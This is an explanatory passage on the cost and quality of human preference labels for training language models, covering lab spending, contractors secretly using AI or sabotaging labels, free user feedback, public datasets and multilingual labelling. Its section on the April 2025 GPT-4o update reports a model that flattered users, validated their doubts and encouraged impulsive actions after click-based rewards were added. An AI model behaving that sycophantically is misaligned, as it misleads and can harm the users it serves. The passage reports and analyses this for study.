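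These conditions can also affect the labels. In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those who had a time estimate for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. OpenAI paid its 2020 annotators by the hour to remove this kind of pressure.

### What the large laboratories spend

Laboratories don't publish their spending on human data, but one supplier's accounts give a minimum. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. These customers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore paid Mercor about $560 million in six months. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) gives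 an estimate of roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory, which it attributes to Time magazine, but it is a weaker source because it is a recruiting company's blog post.

At $1.30 each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat would have cost $1.8 million. At that price, $1 billion would buy 770 million comparisons, far more than any published dataset contains. Much of today's money evidently buys other things, such as expert time, tests of professional skills and simulated workplaces where AI agents practise. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, lists all of these among the company's products and announces new investment at a valuation of $20 billion.

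### Raters who use AI

Some of this money pays for judgements made by AI instead of people. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article in the technology publication 404 Media, reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI in their tasks. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". The rules forbid reviewers to use AI, even for grammar or translation. They also forbid automatic AI detectors, because these are unreliable. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said that it removes people once it confirms that they have used AI for a task.

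Nobody has published the share of labels affected. In an older experiment, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology hired 44 people for online tasks and estimated that AI had done 33% to 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. Reviewers at OpenAI's contractors look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast work. A written critique can show all three signs, but a choice between two responses can show only unusual speed.

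Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox they had chosen responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The table shows how such labels would dilute a dataset. It assumes, as before, that honest annotators match the shared preference 84% of the time.

| Labels in the dataset | Share that match the shared preference | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
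| All honest | 84% | 0.36 bits |
| 10% random | 81% | 0.29 bits |
| 20% random | 77% | 0.22 bits |
| 10% deliberately reversed | 77% | 0.22 bits |

A reversed label lowers average accuracy exactly twice as much as a random one. If the developer knows who made each label, it can discard the work of an annotator who chose at random and could even learn from a saboteur by reversing the saboteur's choices.

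A label that a rater copies from a language model may well be accurate, but it is worth about as much as any other AI label, which the developer could have generated for a cent or two. Its errors are also harder to average out, because many raters may consult the same model and so make the same mistakes.

AI-generated labels passed off as human do the most damage when developers use them to check an AI judge. Suppose the judge agrees with genuine human labels 75% of the time, but 20% of the labels in the check come from the judge itself. Measured agreement rises to $0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 80\%$, even though the judge is no better.

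### Free labels from users

A company with a popular product can collect its users' reactions without paying for them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If one user in a thousand clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down once a week, OpenAI would receive 900,000 reactions a week, while a new company with 1,000 users would receive one. Buying 900,000 reactions at $1.30 each would cost about $1.2 million.

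Users also supply realistic prompts. In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique several possible responses. OpenAI removes usernames and tries to filter out personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. This reduces users' privacy, and most of them probably don't realise that a person may read their conversations.

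A thumbs-up is a weaker label than a comparison. It rates a single response on its own and comes only from users who choose to click. It can also reward the wrong quality, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward signal in reinforcement learning and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

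A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward model scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the model of users' clicks scores it 0.5 points below. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply leads by

$$0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14$$

If clicks make up 40% of the reward, the less flattering answer scores 0.02 lower than the flattering one. Training now favours flattery, even though neither reward model has changed. Collecting more clicks would only measure the same preference more precisely.

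OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But such trials measure clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could easily share the bias of the clicks used in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

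OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. By September 2026, OpenAI was paying contractors in Project Lily partly to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, which free labels had helped to cause.

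Williams also found a preference for sycophantic responses among the paid annotators in Anthropic's comparisons. But a company can give annotators instructions and dismiss those who ignore them, which it can't do with its users.

### Academic groups and small companies

Academic groups can now run preference training without buying any labels, as Zephyr's developers did in 2023. Banerjee and colleagues' experiments took about 9,650 hours in total on Nvidia A40 processors, or 50 days on a machine with eight of them. The team published its code and settings, and used only models that anyone can download.

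The price of $1.30 per human example also matters less to a group that can use existing data. The study priced the public datasets at what it would cost to collect them again, but downloading them is free. Their quality varies widely, though:

| Public dataset | Source of the preferences | Licence | Result in the fixed-budget study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Annotators following written guidelines | Any use, with credit | Helpfulness improved steadily with more data |
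| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers chatting with a model | Any use, with the licence notice | Between HelpSteer3 and SHP |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | Trained contractors | Any use, with the licence notice | Large gains only at about 10,000 examples |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Votes on Reddit comments | No formal licence | Helpfulness fell below the untrained level |

SHP is free and is the largest of these datasets, with about 385,000 examples, but it made all three models worse. Reddit votes depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's replies. Stricter filtering did not solve the problem.

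Small companies face two further limits. First, some data is for non-commercial use only, including the synthetic datasets from the fixed-budget study, because they build on a collection of characters with such a licence. Generating a similar dataset from other material would cost about $1,000 to $2,000. Second, no public dataset records how a particular company wants its work done. Foody argues that companies can adapt open models with a fraction of a leading laboratory's resources if they have the right data and tests, which Mercor sells. So far, companies that don't make foundation models account for only about 9% of Mercor's revenue, or $55 million in half a year.

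### Less-used languages and specialist fields

The fixed-budget study used only English data, so its prices and win rates may not hold for other languages. Developers working in other languages can start with open data. The OpenAssistant volunteers wrote in 35 languages, and NVIDIA describes HelpSteer3's preference data as covering diverse tasks and languages. Some training also carries over between languages, as it did for InstructGPT.

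AI labels are less certain to help, because the model that writes the responses and the model that judges them must both know the language well. Both are likely to be weak in languages with little text online, so AI labels may be least reliable where human labels are hardest to find.

Large laboratories can afford to hire speakers of languages other than English. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, a journalism graduate in Canada who spent six months at xAI. Part of her job was training the company's chatbot, Grok, to speak and understand these languages. A small group would need $25,000 to $42,000, before any supplier's fee, for 10,000 judgements from Malay speakers paid $30 to $50 an hour.

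In specialist fields, the obstacle is the price of hiring experts. HelpSteer3 covers more than general conversation, but a public dataset can't cover every profession. When a program can check the answer, experts don't have to judge each response.

Rubrics may be the cheapest alternative for other work. If an attorney charging $400 an hour took 30 minutes to write each one, which is a guess, 100 rubrics would cost $20,000. Collecting 10,000 individual judgements would cost $333,000. The rubrics would cover only 100 prompts, but a model could use them to score any number of responses. The attorney would still have to check that the model applied them correctly.

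### Whose preferences the model follows

A group with $400 can run preference training, but if it buys synthetic labels, the model learns the preferences of the AI judge. In the fixed-budget study, the judge was instructed to score helpfulness by giving "the ranking that the majority of humans would give", without being told which humans, so it had to rely on its own training. Downloading human labels has a similar limit, because someone else has already chosen the annotators and written their guidelines.

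A group can take more control by writing its own principles for the judge, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI. It can then ask the people the model is meant to serve to label a small sample, and measure how often the judge agrees with them. A sample of 500 comparisons gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. At five minutes per comparison, the labels would cost about $625 with generalists paid $15 an hour, or $1,250 to $2,100 with Malay speakers. Checking a judge takes far fewer labels than training a model on human choices, but if the judge fails the check and better instructions do not help, the group will still need thousands of human labels.

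Supplying labels does not give people this control either. Contractors in Project Lily follow an instruction guide that defines an excellent response. ChatGPT's users can give whatever feedback they like, but OpenAI decides which reward signals to use and how much each one counts. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that user feedback is critical but that interpreting it correctly is "ultimately our responsibility".
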